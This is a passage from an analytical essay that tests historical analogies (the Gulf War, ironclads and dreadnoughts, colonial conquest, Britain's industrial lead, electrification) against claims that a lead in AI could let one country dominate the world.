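AI could help the less skilled side, which would weaken the interaction Biddle describes. A follower's AI could remind crews to dig in and post lookouts even if it were worse than the leader's. In hacking, though, a defender has to protect millions of lines of code, and one mistake may be enough to let an attacker in. A lead in finding such mistakes could therefore be a large advantage even against a competent opponent.

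The coalition's victory also owed a lot to politics. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how Soviet cooperation helped the United States assemble a broad coalition through the United Nations. Although Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power on its side, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) criticises the United States for ending the war haphazardly. The lead brought a quick victory over one isolated country, which is far less than world domination.

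### Fleets, conquest and chess ratings

Kokotajlo makes a bolder historical claim. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. He illustrates this with the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in points, *d*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

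A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance of winning. Kokotajlo suggests that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939, and would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910 if sent back in time. He puts Germany and its allies in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them about a 15% chance of winning.

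These ratings measure who would win, not how much better the winner's technology has to be. In Tullock's contest function, where *m* sets how steep the returns to strength are, odds of ten to one require ten times the enemy's strength if *m* is 1, but only 26% more if *m* is 10. Calling a lead "400 points" therefore assumes a value for *m*.

Chess ratings also rely on a player being equally strong in every game, while a country's strength depends on where it fights and what it wants. North Vietnam outlasted the United States in Vietnam, but it could never have invaded California. In 2001 the United States quickly drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan, where their serious weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, but they returned to power 20 years later. Likewise, the German army of 1939 would have struggled to get enough fuel and spare parts in the world of 1910.

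Kokotajlo's strongest examples are warships, since a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat many older ones. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in one afternoon. But the Union's ironclad *Monitor* arrived that night and fought the *Virginia* to a draw the next day, so the Confederacy's overwhelming local lead lasted less than 24 hours.

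Leads between the great powers lasted longer, but far less than 30 years. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a larger and faster one 13 months later. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so it lost much of its existing advantage. Germany had a comparable battleship in service by 1909, but Britain stayed ahead until the First World War by building more of the new ships.

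Similarly, an AI laboratory that develops a new training method may make its own older models obsolete along with everyone else's, and the advantage may then go to whoever has the most chips.

A technological lead was decisive in some colonial wars but not in others. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. Two years earlier, though, Ethiopia had defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa. Ethiopia had around 100,000 soldiers, many with modern rifles obtained from European countries, including Italy. It could not have made these rifles itself, but competition between the leading powers had helped it get them.

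Many conquests also depended on local allies. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital the following year. He took the city in 1521 with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed much of its population. At Plassey in 1757, the battle that began Britain's conquest of Bengal, most of the soldiers on the British side were Indian, and a commander on the other side had secretly agreed not to fight.

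Disease could also protect the weaker side. Europeans had better guns than most African armies for centuries but controlled little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. In the 1820s and 1830s, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly of malaria and yellow fever. Conquest became much easier once Europeans used quinine against malaria. Their earlier lead in weapons had been worth little because they lacked this protection.

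AI might remove one of these limits. Conquerors needed local soldiers, clerks and police because they had too few of their own, and Aschenbrenner warns that robots could do this work for a dictator. If so, a future conqueror would depend much less on anyone's cooperation. But building robots good enough to police a country would require factories and raw materials as well as good AI.

Kokotajlo writes that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. No country ever had a 30-year lead over all the other great powers, so his claim about what such a lead would have brought is a guess, though a fairly plausible one. It offers little support for the idea that a lead of months would be enough today, especially since he later withdrew his argument that a modern project could easily get the equivalent of 30 years ahead.

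### Britain's industrial lead

People who expect dominance see the Industrial Revolution as proof that one country can pull far ahead. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. People who expect a gradual spread point out that Britain never produced most of the world's output and that other countries caught up.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output was about 1% in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. These figures match Davidson's eightfold rise, but much of that rise came before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's output grew about 3.4-fold relative to the rest of the world's. This smaller rise still supports Davidson's argument, because it is slightly more than the threefold gain that would give the United States half of world output.

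But Britain's rise took 170 years and eventually stopped. The American economy overtook Britain's in total size in the 1870s, and Germany was producing more steel by the 1890s. Britain's industry helped it build the world's strongest navy and largest empire, but Britain could not dominate Europe's other great powers and usually fought them alongside allies.

Britain had tried to protect its lead, without much success. From 1719 it was illegal to recruit skilled British workers to practise their trade abroad, and from 1774 Parliament banned the export of more and more kinds of machinery. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorised the design of its spinning machines, emigrated to the United States. The next year he had the machines running in Rhode Island, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright had patented the original in England. William Cockerill,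 another English mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Parliament dropped the ban on recruiting workers in 1824 and the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

Kokotajlo argues that AI projects can keep secrets better than whole economies can. Thousands of British mill workers and mechanics knew how the machines worked, and their employers could hardly watch them all. An AI company can limit knowledge of its most valuable methods to a few hundred people and keep its best model on guarded computers. Its secrecy also needs to last only a few years to matter, while Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

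Slater had to cross an ocean and build each machine by hand, whereas a spy can send a stolen AI method abroad in seconds, and a rival with enough chips can use it within weeks. But AI hardware is much harder to copy than his spinning machines were, because nobody could memorise how to build one of ASML's chip-printing machines. Britain's failure is therefore strong evidence that ideas are hard to protect, and weaker evidence that controls on chip exports will fail.

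### Electricity

People who expect AI to pay off slowly most often compare it to electricity. Practical generators were available by about 1870, and Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1919, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

The military effects were slow and indirect. Ding and Dafoe argue that these effects came through improvements such as radio and more productive factories, rather than through one decisive electric weapon. A follower could also use these improvements better than the countries that invented them. In 1905, the Japanese and Russian fleets both had radio, a European invention. A Japanese ship reported the Russian fleet's approach by radio, which helped the Japanese navy intercept the fleet near the island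 of Tsushima and destroy it.

The countries that made the early discoveries did not always gain the most from them. The British scientist Michael Faraday discovered how to generate electricity from magnetism in 1831, but Britain was slow to electrify. Just before the First World War, London had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, so equipment bought in one district might not work in the next. The United States and Germany built larger and better-connected networks.

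Ding finds the same pattern in the United States' overtaking of Britain before the First World War. In his account, European scientists were often ahead, but the United States rose because it trained many more engineers to spread machine tools and standardised parts through its industries. Electricity spread too late to explain much of this rise. His evidence suggests that a small lead in invention is worth less than a large lead in use, though it does not show that inventing first is useless.

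Like electricity, AI has many uses and requires new ways of working. But AI can help with the reorganisation, which electric motors could not, and a software company can start using a new model in an afternoon. The history of electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to how AI will spread through hospitals and armies, but a poor guide to how fast AI will spread through software and AI research.

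### What analogies can establish

| Case | Size of the lead | What it brought | Why it ended or fell short | What AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | Four years of sole possession | Some deterrence, but no domination | Few bombs and bombers, no will to attack, a Soviet bomb | Possible sole possession, but software is much faster to copy |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's estimate | A quick victory with very low losses | Limited aims, and later enemies avoided open battle | Ability to exploit an enemy's mistakes |
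| Warships, 1859–1914 | One day to a few years | Local or temporary superiority | Rivals built the same type of ship | New designs that make old ones obsolete |
| Colonial conquest | Often decades | Large empires | Disease, local resistance, rival powers and their arms sales | Rivals that can supply weaker countries |
| Britain's industrial lead | About 20 years in cotton spinning | A threefold rise in its share of world output after 1700 | Workers and designs went abroad | Ideas that leak, but hardware that is harder to copy |
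| Electricity | Often a few years in invention, but decades in use | Higher productivity and better communications | Others adopted it more widely | Need to reorganise work, though AI can help with this |

The cases are enough to refute some sweeping claims. A technological lead can bring more than a modest military advantage, as it did in the Gulf War and at Omdurman. But having a revolutionary weapon first does not automatically bring world domination, as the atomic monopoly showed.

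Historical comparisons are of limited use for estimating how likely dominance is, because people tend to choose the cases that suit them. They can make a lead in weapons look unbeatable or nearly worthless, depending on whether they pick the battle of Omdurman in 1898 or Adwa in 1896. A fairer test would list technological leads before looking at how they turned out. The list would have to include Germany, which fired the first ballistic missiles used in war in 1944 and was among the first countries to fly jet fighters in combat, but lost the war the following year.

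Institutions also have reasons to prefer certain examples. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes how American generals promoted the Gulf War as a model of future wars while they were keen to protect their newly restored prestige. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, expected the war to become as powerful a source of lessons for policymakers as Munich and Vietnam. Biddle warned that forces planned using the war as a yardstick might be too small against a skilled enemy and larger than necessary against an unskilled one.

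None of these technologies could improve itself. Machine tools helped people make better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design new ones. But people still had to come up with the improvements, and a country could not double its supply of good engineers in a few months. In every case, rivals eventually learned faster than the leader invented. That might change if AI takes over AI research and its advances speed up further research enough, but no historical case can show whether it will.

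History is a better guide to what happens after a country gets ahead than to how it gets ahead. Even if AI could design a new weapon in a day, a country would still have to build enough of these weapons, get them past the enemy's defences and decide to use them. The United States had not done all three against the Soviet Union by the time the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb.
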